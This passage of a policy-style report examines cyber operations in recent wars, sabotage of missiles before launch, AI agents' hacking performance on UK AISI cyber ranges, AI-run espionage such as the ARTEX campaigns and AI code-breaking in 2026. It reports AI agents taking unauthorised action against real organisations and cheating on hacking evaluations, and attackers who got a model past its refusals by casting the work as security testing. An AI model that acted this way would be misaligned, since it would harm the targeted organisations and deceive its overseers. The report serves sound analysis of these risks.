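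Nobody has said how long the disruption lasted, but it did not need to last long. The bombers hit all three sites in under half an hour, though they also had to fly in and out. A Cyber Command spokesperson confirmed that the command had supported the operation, and General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, publicly praised it. The main independent evidence that the cyberattack worked is that Iran did not fire its air-defence missiles, but this has other possible causes. Joshi notes that Israel and the United States had already severely degraded Iran's air defences during 2024 and 2025, and the main bombers were stealth aircraft. The cyberattack may have been a useful precaution against defences that could have done little anyway.

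### Caracas, January 2026

On 3 January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Trump said the city's lights had gone out "due to a certain expertise that we have". Caine said Cyber Command, Space Command and others had been "layering different effects" to open a path for the helicopters. According to The Record, officials credit cyber operations with cutting power to the capital and disrupting air-defence radar and handheld radios.

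The evidence that a cyberattack caused the Caracas blackout is weak. Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) reports that former officials and experts saw signs of a cyberattack, but also that the Venezuelan grid was exceptionally fragile. Videos from Caracas show bullet holes, wrecked equipment and oil leaks at at least three substations. In CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* (2026), engineers and military experts who watched the videos said the physical damage alone could explain the outages. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian harm in wars, independently confirmed the locations of two of the damaged substations.

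The length of the outages also suggests that equipment was damaged. Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan systems engineer who works with a team in the country, said that only a few areas lost power, for a couple of hours. An outage caused by hacking alone might have ended within minutes, once operators switched the power back on. Patrick Miller, who runs a grid security consultancy, asked why anyone planning to shoot up the substations would need hackers.

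Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, replied that a cyberattack is temporary, but if it comes first, more missiles get through to do permanent damage. Louise Marie Hurel, in RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity* (2026), adds another possible cause, the "graphite bomb", which disables electrical grids. She thinks that the United States almost certainly had access to Venezuelan networks beforehand, but that outsiders cannot tell whether it used the access to switch anything off or only to watch.

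The air defences were an even poorer test of what hackers can do to a working radar network. Venezuela's Russian-made S-300 and Buk missile systems were not connected to radar when the Americans arrived, and important parts were in storage, according to New York Times findings reported in The Moscow Times' *Russian Air Defenses in Venezuela Failed During U.S. Operation* (2026). Some of the systems may not have worked for years. The Americans also brought Growlers, aircraft that jam radar, which Janes identified as part of the force that cleared the way. The United States lost none of its more than 150 aircraft, according to CSIS's *The Geopolitics of Maduro's Capture*.

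Hurel also recalls a much larger blackout in 2019, which Maduro blamed on an American cyberattack. Most experts blamed decay and a fire that destroyed transmission lines. This is an example of Acton's worry about the worn-out part, since a government that expected hackers blamed them for the failure of its own neglected grid.

### The opening of the Iran war, February 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Two days later, Caine said that Cyber Command and Space Command had been the "first movers". He said their operations had disrupted Iranian communications and sensor networks and left Iran "without the ability to see, coordinate or respond effectively". Matishak, in *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says*, called Caine's statement the most public acknowledgement yet of Cyber Command's part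 in a major operation. More than 1,000 strikes followed these operations in the first 24 hours, some on ballistic missile sites, according to Chomsky in *U.S. space and cyber forces lead early phase of Operation Epic Fury*.

Caine's claim is broad, and he did not say what was disrupted or for how long. Iran soon struck American bases in Bahrain, Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, as Hurel notes in RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty*. The disruption may have made Iran's response slower or clumsier, but it did not prevent it.

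The best-documented operation was much narrower. *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (Uren, 2026) summarises reporting by the Financial Times, whose sources said that Israel had been watching nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras. One camera showed where senior officials' bodyguards parked at Khamenei's compound. This footage and access to mobile phone networks helped confirm that a meeting there was going ahead. The CIA also passed on information from human sources about Khamenei's location. Hackers then disrupted the phone system near the compound so that nobody could warn the guards. The disruption had to last only until the missiles landed, but the access had taken years to build.

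### Why the effects are short-lived

Uren estimates that the advantage lasted about four hours. Hacked cameras are useful for learning people's routines, but people abandon those routines and go to bunkers once bombs fall. Iran also shut down its internet about four hours into the attack, which limited what hackers could do from then on. Hacking was probably not the only reason for the shutdown, since Iran usually responds to unrest this way. Uren suspects that the more successful a hacking campaign is, the more likely its victim is to disconnect.

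Caine described a longer effort, a "continuous layering" of effects through the first 57 hours. Both accounts could be right, because new operations can continue after the most valuable access, built up over years, is gone. Hurel thought the cases of Ukraine and Venezuela suggested that cyber effects matter most at the start of a campaign, but she left open whether the Iran war would fit.

Physical force has to follow a cyberattack at once, because the victim will restore whatever the hackers switched off. Hurel goes further and argues that once an operation is under way, bombing infrastructure is more certain to work than hacking it. Like the United States, Russia has combined hacking with physical attack. Its military hackers cut power in Ukraine in 2022 in coordination with missile strikes.

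The 2019 operation is the exception, since it was a substitute for force and no bombing followed it. A temporary effect was enough if the aim was to retaliate without killing anyone, but an attacker using Acton's "pause button" against a nuclear arsenal would need its missiles to land before the pause ended.

### Where AI came in

AI was reportedly used in these operations for intelligence and planning. No source describes an AI system carrying out the cyberattacks. Lawfare noted reports that Anthropic's model Claude had helped the US military select targets in Iran, and The Spectator described AI as a key part of how targets were queued in the campaign.

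The fullest account is the Wall Street Journal's, which DCOD's *L'IA accélère les frappes pendant que l'Iran contre-attaque en ligne* (2026) summarises in French. Human analysts could typically examine only about 4 per cent of the intelligence they received. AI systems can go through intercepted conversations, radar images and hacked surveillance video in hours, summarising the conversations and identifying particular models of vehicle or aircraft. A change of target may require a different aircraft, crew and refuelling plan, and AI can help staff replan in days instead of weeks. In a series of exercises, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched its best targeting record from Iraq with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000.

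The last figure comes from exercises, and the praise for Claude comes from officials who use it. Still, faster planning makes hacking more useful, even if AI plays no part in the hacking. An attacker may lose access to a rival's network at any time, and is less likely to lose that access before the aircraft take off if it can plan the strike in days.

### The case for stopping missiles before launch

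Supporters of left-of-launch operations point out that each interceptor is expensive and may miss, and that a rival can build more missiles. Brian McKeon, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress in 2016 that tools for use before launch would "reduce the burden" on interceptors.

If an opponent fired ten missiles and the defender sent one interceptor at each, an average of 5.6 missiles would get through at the 44 per cent success rate from the American tests. If earlier sabotage had ruined three of the ten (an invented figure), seven would fly and an average of 3.9 would get through. If the missiles carried nuclear warheads, that could mean one or two fewer destroyed cities. This is a reason to add sabotage to other defences, but not a reason to feel safe from a nuclear-armed opponent.

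The other attraction is that such operations may kill nobody, as in 2019. Trump administration officials also argued in private that there was a legal basis for sabotaging North Korean tests, because the UN Security Council had banned them, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. William Perry, a former defence secretary, liked the idea because sabotaged tests make a country's engineers spend time looking for causes.

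### The case against

Andrew Futter, a British scholar of nuclear weapons, argued in 2016 for the Arms Control Association that cyberattacks would change the nature of missile defence. Interceptors are used only after a missile has been fired, but a cyberattack probably has to come before the launch, so a rival cannot easily see it as defensive. In 2016 Russia and China could also count American interceptors and tell that there were too few to stop their missiles, but they cannot count hidden code or check that its target is North Korea.

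Futter expected the suspicion to do harm even if the United States never meant to disarm either country. Russia would have more reason to keep its forces on high alert. China, with a smaller arsenal, might build more weapons and reconsider its promise not to use them first. China has since greatly enlarged its arsenal, but this does little to confirm his prediction, because it had other reasons to do so, such as American missile defences and precise conventional weapons. He also warned that the United States would make cyberattacks on missile systems seem normal, though it relies on computers as much as anyone.

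Patricia Lewis and Beyza Unal, both then at Chatham House, point out in *The Destabilizing Danger of Cyberattacks on Missile Systems* (2019) that a country whose missile fails may never learn whether the cause was a bad design, an ordinary fault or malware planted months earlier. Even a bluff about a cyberattack can therefore make a government doubt its missiles. In a war, that government may decide to fire them while it still can.

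This last step is the least certain part of the argument. Doubt made many of the wargame players more careful, and neither North Korea after 2017 nor Iran after 2019 rushed to use its missiles, though neither was losing a war at the time. Iran fired soon after the United States disrupted its communications in 2026, but it was under heavy bombing and would surely have fired anyway.

In *The U.S. wants to stop North Korean missiles before they launch* (Good Authority, 2017), Gartzke and Lindsay accept some of the case for slowing a missile programme and object mainly to plans for stopping an actual launch. Such a plan would create the kind of secret advantage they warned about in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*. They think slowing a programme could also backfire, because a country that discovers sabotage may conclude that its enemy fears the weapon and try harder to build it.

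The distinction is useful, but a victim may be unable to draw it. If North Korean engineers found a tampered part in a test missile, they would have to ask whether the missiles already in service contained the same part. Farley, writing on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, raises a similar problem with the Bulava, a submarine-launched missile that carries part of Russia's second strike and failed a series of tests. Everything suggested that the Russian aerospace industry was to blame, but the Kremlin might have been harder to convince of this if it had just read about sabotage in North Korea.

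### What carries over to Russia or China

None of the Iranian or Venezuelan targets was a nuclear force, and the North Korean missiles were unarmed and being tested. Erica Lonergan, who published earlier work on escalation under the name Borghard, called the operations in Iran and Venezuela ideal uses of hacking to support conventional forces. She told The Record that she would not draw conclusions from them about a conflict with China.

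Timing accounts for much of the difference. Suppose an attacker has a 90 per cent chance each month of keeping its access. If it plans a raid for next month, it will probably still have access. If it must wait two years for an opponent to launch missiles, the chance falls to 0.9²⁴, or about 8 per cent. A skilled attacker would keep renewing its access, as China's hackers did in American infrastructure, but each visit risks discovery.

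An attack on nuclear forces would also have to succeed more completely. American aircraft needed a few air-defence batteries to be out of action for about an hour or less, and if one had worked, the United States might have lost a plane. An attacker that overlooked one Chinese or Russian missile submarine could lose several cities. Nuclear command systems are also harder to reach and have more backups than a traffic camera or a neglected power grid. The 2025 operation is the best evidence that American hackers can disrupt a capable state's military network at a chosen hour, but the defences in that case were already in poor shape.

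One lesson that does carry over is that the US military now plans cyber operations together with conventional ones. Lieutenant General William Hartman, then acting head of Cyber Command, told senators in early 2026 that the military now treats a cyber capability just like a physical weapon. The Joint Staff has set up a group to build non-kinetic effects into every operation. Russia and China will have noticed, as Hurel expects, and they now have good reason to think that a conventional war with the United States would begin with attacks on their sensors and communications.

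This makes Acton's misinterpreted warning more likely. In Iran, phones and sensors failed very shortly before bombs killed the country's leader. If radars and the leadership's telephones failed in Beijing during a war over Taiwan, Chinese officers might expect the same. Some of that equipment may also serve China's nuclear forces, and China, unlike Iran and Venezuela, has nuclear weapons it could use out of mistaken fear. China could guard against losing its leaders in the first hour by authorising commanders in advance to launch nuclear weapons (predelegation), but an ordinary network fault in a crisis would then be far more dangerous.

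## Tests and observed use of AI for breaking into networks

In the American operations against Iran and Venezuela, AI reportedly helped with intelligence and planning while people did the hacking. Elsewhere, AI agents have begun to do the hacking themselves, in government tests and in real espionage campaigns. This evidence shows how fast AI's hacking skills are improving and which parts of an attack still depend on people, though none of it comes from a nuclear command system.

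### The AI Security Institute's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges and lets a model attack them without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, from the American company Anthropic, became the first model to complete all the steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

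A newer version of Mythos did better in May, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. That version also became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covered a much harder range.

| Range | Month in 2026 | Model | Complete successes |
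|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | Newer Mythos | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May | Newer Mythos | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Small gains in reliability at each step can greatly raise a model's success rate on long tasks. If one failure ended an attempt and every step were equally hard, a model that succeeded at each of 32 steps 96.3 per cent of the time would finish about 30 per cent of its attempts. At 98.4 per cent per step, it would finish about 60 per cent. A model that fails at a long attack today may therefore be close to succeeding.

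Zero Energy represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research areas, and software on each machine looks for intruders. Unlike the designers of The Last Ones, the team planted no route to the target. AISI told the models only that they had to gain administrative control of the research area. They formed theories about the defences, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

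On AISI's hardened cyber range, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed.

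The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. Nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack, and the testers had disabled one of Windows' protections because it did not work well in the simulation. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking through to them, although they still had no passwords. AISI described this as a position of "assumed compromise", as quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The test is therefore strong evidence about what a model can do once inside a network, but weak evidence about whether it can get in. AISI plans to test both starting points in the next version.

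GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which gives 95 per cent confidence that it would beat this network at least 78 per cent of the time. Other networks could be easier or harder. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, but noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026)). He thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves.

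Safeguards only partly prevent misuse. OpenAI says that the public version of Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests for forbidden hacking help in its tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, a user who made eight would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once, though OpenAI also monitors accounts. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have no such monitoring. In July AISI found that the best of them matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. A major state does not have to wait for them, since it can train its own models without safeguards or try to steal someone else's.

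### Espionage run largely by AI agents

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model for espionage. The hackers persuaded Claude that it was working for a security company testing defences. Claude then carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation independently, against about 30 targets that included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*. Some of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic had also described an earlier nine-month campaign against Vietnamese telephone companies and government databases, in which a Chinese group used Claude more as an adviser and programmer.

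Anthropic later concluded that the software around a model would increasingly set the most dangerous users apart from others. This software gives a model tools and a memory, and lets it link the stages of an attack. By the autumn of 2026 hackers could download a ready-made version called ARTEX, which a Chinese engineer had released as a tool for testing security. He withdrew the code in October after reports of abuse, but copies kept circulating.

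CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes the largest known case. A group linked to China, which the American security company calls Vapor Panda, began using the AI-driven ARTEX on 17 October. Over the next 11 days it attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries and American defence and semiconductor companies. CrowdStrike confirmed that the hackers had been active inside nine of these organisations. The count rises to about 140 if it includes signs of intrusion that CrowdStrike judged with moderate confidence. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) lists the nuclear industry among the American targets, alongside pharmaceuticals and finance, but does not mention weapons.

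A CrowdStrike executive said that a hacker at a keyboard typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. People still chose the targets and gave instructions in Chinese at decision points. In a separate campaign against universities and schools in Africa and Latin America, hackers broke in by hand and started using an AI agent two weeks later. The agent took three to four days to reach the accounts that control the whole network (Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026)).

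Google's threat researchers had seen no hacking without any human direction, and one of them called the Vapor Panda campaign a warning shot from unskilled hackers, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. The campaign got into 140 organisations in 11 days, which is worrying if the hackers were unskilled. In an alert of 13 November, the FBI said that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets, and that some intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours (The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026)). In December the bureau warned that attackers were using such tools against governments, police and critical infrastructure, but ThreatRoundup noted that it did not name the victims or say how many there were.

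The November 2025 campaign and Vapor Panda's were both mainly espionage, and no public report describes an AI agent switching off a power grid for a government. So far, the cases fit Rovner's picture of an intelligence contest that now moves faster. But shared tools make it harder to identify who is responsible for an intrusion. State groups, extortion gangs and individuals have all used ARTEX. CrowdStrike thought that one person in China, with no confirmed link to the state, had probably used it against South Korean banks. In 1998 American officials mistook teenagers' intrusions for Iraq's. A government that found ARTEX in a military network during a crisis would have even less evidence of who was responsible, because almost anyone could be using the tool.

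### Sulmeyer's three constraints

Michael Sulmeyer (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that people have long described cyber weapons as strategic, meaning able to do broad and lasting damage to a country's power, but have used them almost entirely for narrower, tactical purposes. He attributes this to three constraints. Attackers could not confidently predict the effects of their operations, complex secrecy rules got in the way, and there were too few experts to mount sophisticated attacks on a large scale. Sulmeyer, who doubted that anyone could sabotage a North Korean missile by hacking it seconds before launch, expects AI agents to make strategic effects much more likely, mainly by relieving the shortage of experts.

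The recent evidence supports his claim about experts. A $168 run that does original security research replaces some very scarce labour, and the FBI's alert suggests that even poorly trained hackers benefit.

AI helps less with the obstacles created by secrecy rules. A general who is not allowed to know about an exploit can't plan a campaign around it, however quickly AI found it. The Joint Staff's new group for building non-kinetic effects into every operation may do more to help. AI could still help indirectly, because an agency that can easily replace an exploit has less reason to hide it from its own military.

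Unpredictable effects are probably the hardest constraint to remove. An AI agent can study a network faster than a person can, but it still has to know how the target's machines and operators will behave when something breaks, and the attacker usually cannot rehearse on the real system. In the earlier example of states A and B, modest doubt about the exploit removed most of A's extra willingness to risk war. If AI produces many more exploits without making their effects more certain, attackers should still rarely have good reason to believe they will escape retaliation, while victims should more often discover intrusions and misread them. On this reasoning, AI adds more to the cybersecurity dilemma than to the secret advantage that worries Gartzke and Lindsay.

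That assumes leaders judge reliability realistically. The wargame teams trusted a card that listed a "high probability of success", and a president might be at least as persuaded by a report that a model had beaten a simulated command system in all twelve attempts.

### Could AI end competition below armed conflict?

Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) go further than Sulmeyer in *The End of the Gray Zone*. They argue that cyber weapons have stayed in the gray zone, meaning competition below armed conflict, because human teams are slow and small, and that AI can address all the main weaknesses at once. Two of their arguments bear directly on nuclear crises.

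A state that reveals an exploit loses it, which is the basis of the cyber commitment problem. Bahrami and colleagues argue that a state with an AI system that constantly finds new exploits could reveal one and deter rivals by showing that it can always find another. If they are right, states could display their hacking ability much as they display missiles in a parade, and a rival would be less likely to misjudge the balance. But a general ability to find flaws does not prove access to a particular command system. The demonstration could also frighten a rival into raising its alert level, since the rival would know that repairing one flaw did not make it safe.

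The other concerns updates that disable an exploit by accident. An AI system could watch the target continuously, adapt to each change and keep several routes open. In the earlier example of an attacker waiting two years, one route had about an 8 per cent chance of lasting. Three independent routes with the same odds would have about a 22 per cent chance that at least one lasts, and replacing lost routes would raise it further. But continuous monitoring also gives the defender more chances to discover the intruder.

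Bahrami and colleagues also question whether the effects of hacking are temporary. They argue that if agents cause new faults faster than people can repair old ones, the damage becomes permanent in practice. Suppose hackers have access to 200 substations and disable 20 a day, while engineers restore 15 a day (the numbers are invented). After ten days, 50 are out of action. But the hackers have now used up their access, and if the engineers closed the flaws as they went, everything is working again by day 14. The damage lasts only if the agents keep finding new ways in as fast as engineers close the old ones.

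Physical destruction is the strongest exception. An American test in 2007 showed that a cyberattack could wreck a 27-ton generator, and the largest transformers take 18 months to three years to replace. A victim can also disconnect, as Iran did about four hours into the 2026 war, but a country cannot easily do without electricity or phones while it works out what happened.

The evidence Bahrami and colleagues present does not fully support their claim. They acknowledge that no complete example of a strategic campaign run with AI is publicly known. Their best case is a series of Israeli operations against Iran, including two that shut down most of the country's petrol stations in 2021 and 2023. They rate Israel's speed and intensity as demonstrated, but find no confirmed change in Iranian behaviour. Several of the operations also predate capable AI agents, so those operations show what skilled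 people could do with years of preparation. For Russia and China, they rate the ability to control effects as "not observed".

Sulmeyer's more selective account fits this evidence better. AI has made hacking cheaper and faster, which should increase competition below armed conflict before reducing it. If an AI-run attack did cause damage on the scale of bombing, the victim might still hold back, since Americans in the Kreps and Schneider survey reacted less strongly to hacking than to bombing. But a nuclear state might not hold back. In 2022 the United States declined to rule out using nuclear weapons first, partly because of non-nuclear weapons that could inflict "strategic-level damage".

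### The contest between repair and attack

Defenders also use AI to find flaws. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems found 86 per cent of the flaws the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code and repaired 68 per cent. Google's Big Sleep agent found a flaw that attackers already knew about and were preparing to use, and the repair was ready within 48 hours. AISI used a model to test its own research platform and, for under £150, found a five-step weakness that would have let an ordinary user read other people's data. Its engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

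In early 2025 Philip Reiner, who runs the Institute for Security and Technology, judged that the advantage was moving towards defenders, except in phishing and deepfakes. In *AI's Implications for Nuclear Weapons Systems*, he expected this to end fairly soon. By March 2026 Bahrami and colleagues thought AI favoured attackers for the time being. An attacker needs only one way in and can run its models without restrictions, while defenders must follow procurement and compliance rules.

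Finding a flaw protects a machine only once the repair is installed, and publishing the repair also shows attackers where to look. According to iTnews, attackers on underground forums claimed in 2025 to have used HexStrike AI, which connects AI models to more than 150 security tools, against flaws in Citrix NetScaler within hours of their disclosure. The claim may have been a boast, but defenders now have to plan for attacks that fast.

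Suppose defenders patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines every h days, and attackers need d days to build a working attack. The share still exposed when the attack is ready is 0.5^(d/h). If h is 10 and d is 20, a quarter of the machines are exposed. If AI cuts d to one day, the share rises to 93 per cent. If defenders also work twenty times faster, cutting h to half a day, the share returns to a quarter. The outcome depends on whether AI speeds up patching as much as it speeds up attacks. The NCSC now advises organisations to patch flaws within hours.

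Many important systems can't do that. Older industrial controls often lack the computing power for modern security software, and an automatic repair could stop the process they run, such as supplying clean water to a military base, an example one specialist gave (MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Feds to Adapt Zero Trust to Protect Critical Infrastructure*). If a plant takes 180 days to halve its number of vulnerable machines, speeding up the attack from 20 days to one raises the exposed share only from 93 to over 99 per cent. Such a plant depends on attackers being unable to reach it. Patrick Miller, the consultant who doubted the need for hackers in Caracas, recommends in Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026) that owners take these systems off the internet.

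People defending military networks also have to choose what to protect. Alex Hornberger, of the agency that runs the US military's networks, said in December, "I can't protect everything at this point", and urged agencies to put more effort into limiting the damage from a break-in and less into repairing every flaw (MeriTalk's *DISA Official Urges Shift in Cyber Defense as AI Accelerates Threats*).

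Defenders can also respond to fast attacks by automating their defences. The FBI wants organisations to contain AI attacks automatically, according to Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*. That is sensible for an office network, but in a missile-warning network, software that disconnects a suspicious machine could leave operators without warning data during a crisis, which is what they would expect an attacker to do.

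### How far the results extend to nuclear command systems

AI tests have not covered isolated military networks. The Zero Energy models started inside the network, and in the campaigns described above the AI model ran on outside computers and sent instructions into the victim's network. In one of Vapor Panda's intrusions, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens (small pieces of text), so the hackers needed a steady connection. A properly isolated command system has no such connection, although some American missile silos turned out not to be isolated. Attackers would have to smuggle in a machine that could run a model, or plant code that works without one. Both require physical or supplier access, and getting that access has always been the hardest part of attacking isolated networks.

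Live defenders could also change the result, and AISI has not yet published a test that includes them. A tool that issues 1,500 commands an hour sends one every 2.4 seconds, which should stand out on a quiet network with predictable traffic. A slower agent would be harder to notice but would lose some of its advantage, which is again Maschmeyer's trade-off between speed and control.

The evidence on whether AI can break into unfamiliar equipment is mixed. Zero Energy used Windows, which is probably the most thoroughly documented system a hacker could face. Success against Cooling Tower suggests that models can handle some industrial equipment. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is rapid progress, but most of the challenges remain unsolved. Nuclear command systems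 include old and specially built equipment that few people outside the programmes have seen. A model has less to learn from when there is no public documentation and no copy to experiment on.

Even complete success in these tests would not prove that an attack would work when it was needed. The models had to gain control of a network once, at any time, without having to keep hidden access for months and then produce a particular effect at a particular minute. An attacker with administrative control of a computer may not know whether shutting it down would stop a launch order or cause the order to be sent by another route. Models might also become better at exploiting encryption than at these tasks, which would threaten the secrecy of communications without giving an attacker control of anything.

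Finally, an agent may do more than its operators intended. AISI reported in 2026 that agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In simulations, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models. It also found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so their scores warrant some caution. For a nuclear power, the greater worry is entanglement between conventional and nuclear systems. An agent sent to map a conventional air-defence network could follow a shared connection into an early-warning system, and the state that sent it might learn of this only when the other side raised its alert level.

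## AI code-breaking and the secrecy of military communications

Anyone with a suitable receiver can record a network's radio and satellite signals without breaking into the network, and only encryption stops them from reading the messages. In late 2026 AI companies told the US government that unreleased models had found weaknesses in encryption already in use. A government that could exploit such weaknesses against military traffic might be able to read a nuclear rival's messages without the rival knowing.

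### The events of late 2026

AI models had been getting better at code-breaking for months. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used Claude Mythos Preview in July to weaken HAWK, a new method for digital signatures, and to attack a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither result affected a system in use. In September an Anthropic engineer, Steve Weis, used Claude to help break an 896-bit key for RSA, one of the oldest public encryption methods. This took about 10 days and thousands of powerful chips, according to the Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. With the standard published method, a 2,048-bit key would take tens of billions of times more work than the 896-bit key.

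In late November, false rumours spread that an American laboratory had broken 2,048-bit RSA, and Elon Musk repeated them. On 30 November Anthropic released four papers about lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two post-quantum standards from the US standards agency NIST. One paper describes a way for a future quantum computer to attack those standards. According to Anthropic's announcement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), the method beats older ones only for keys much larger than anyone uses. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that a panel of outside cryptographers estimated the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even against the weakest versions of the standards, compared with roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

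On 2 December, the NSA notified owners of national security systems that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use. In the notice, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the agency called these discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said in a joint statement that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread ...". Some of the difference in tone comes from the intended readers. The notice was for people who run classified and military networks and must protect secrets for decades, while the joint statement was meant to reassure the public.

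Eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Apple and Microsoft, endorsed the government's call to adopt the post-quantum standards as soon as possible. On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, said that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's lattice papers. He would not name the algorithms, and he expected the threat to remain "the domain of national security" and out of criminals' reach (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

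On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had discovered flaws in some of the encryption used on the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics, and the post-quantum standards do not share them. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They promised stronger safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, and brought forward the deadline for converting their own systems to post-quantum encryption by several years, to the first half of 2027.

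The NSA's request to pause this research is well reported, but accounts differ on whether the laboratories complied, and nobody has established how each one responded. The New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause, and HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* adds that it wanted any further work limited to small teams that coordinate closely with it. The 5 December statement does not announce a pause. The companies defended testing their models' code-breaking ability and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same things. An AFP report, published as Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), described this as apparent confirmation that testing was continuing. A day later, VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret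 scramble to slow down AI* that the government had asked the laboratories to pause but that it was unclear whether all of them did.

In VandeHei's slightly different account of the findings, the companies, including Google to a lesser extent, have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could if they used enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work and finish it.

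### Which kinds of encryption are exposed

Most encrypted links scramble messages with a shared-key cipher such as AES, which requires both ends to have the same key. They use public-key methods to agree on that key, even if an eavesdropper hears everything they send. Dasgupta (2026), in *An AI finding, an NSA warning, a Chrome deadline*, compares this key agreement to mixing paint, which is easy to do and practically impossible to undo.

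Suppose two stations publicly agree on the numbers 5 and 23. The first station secretly picks 7, raises 5 to the power of 7, divides by 23 and transmits the remainder, which is 17. The second does the same with its own secret number, 3, and transmits 10. The first station then raises 10 to the power of 7, the second raises 17 to the power of 3, and after dividing by 23 both have a remainder of 14, which becomes their shared key. An eavesdropper who heard 17 and 10 must find which power of 5 leaves one of those remainders when divided by 23. That takes a few tries here, but nobody knows a practical way to do it when the numbers are hundreds of digits long. Elliptic-curve methods use points on a curve instead, which allows much shorter keys.

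| Method | Main use | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AES-256 | Scrambling the message | No practical attack known |
| RSA | Agreeing keys, signatures | 896-bit key broken; 3,072-bit keys still acceptable to the NSA as a stopgap |
| 256-bit elliptic curves | Agreeing keys, signatures | Widely suspected to be the weak point, but unconfirmed |
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Agreeing keys (ML-KEM), signatures (ML-DSA) | Only an impractical quantum attack |

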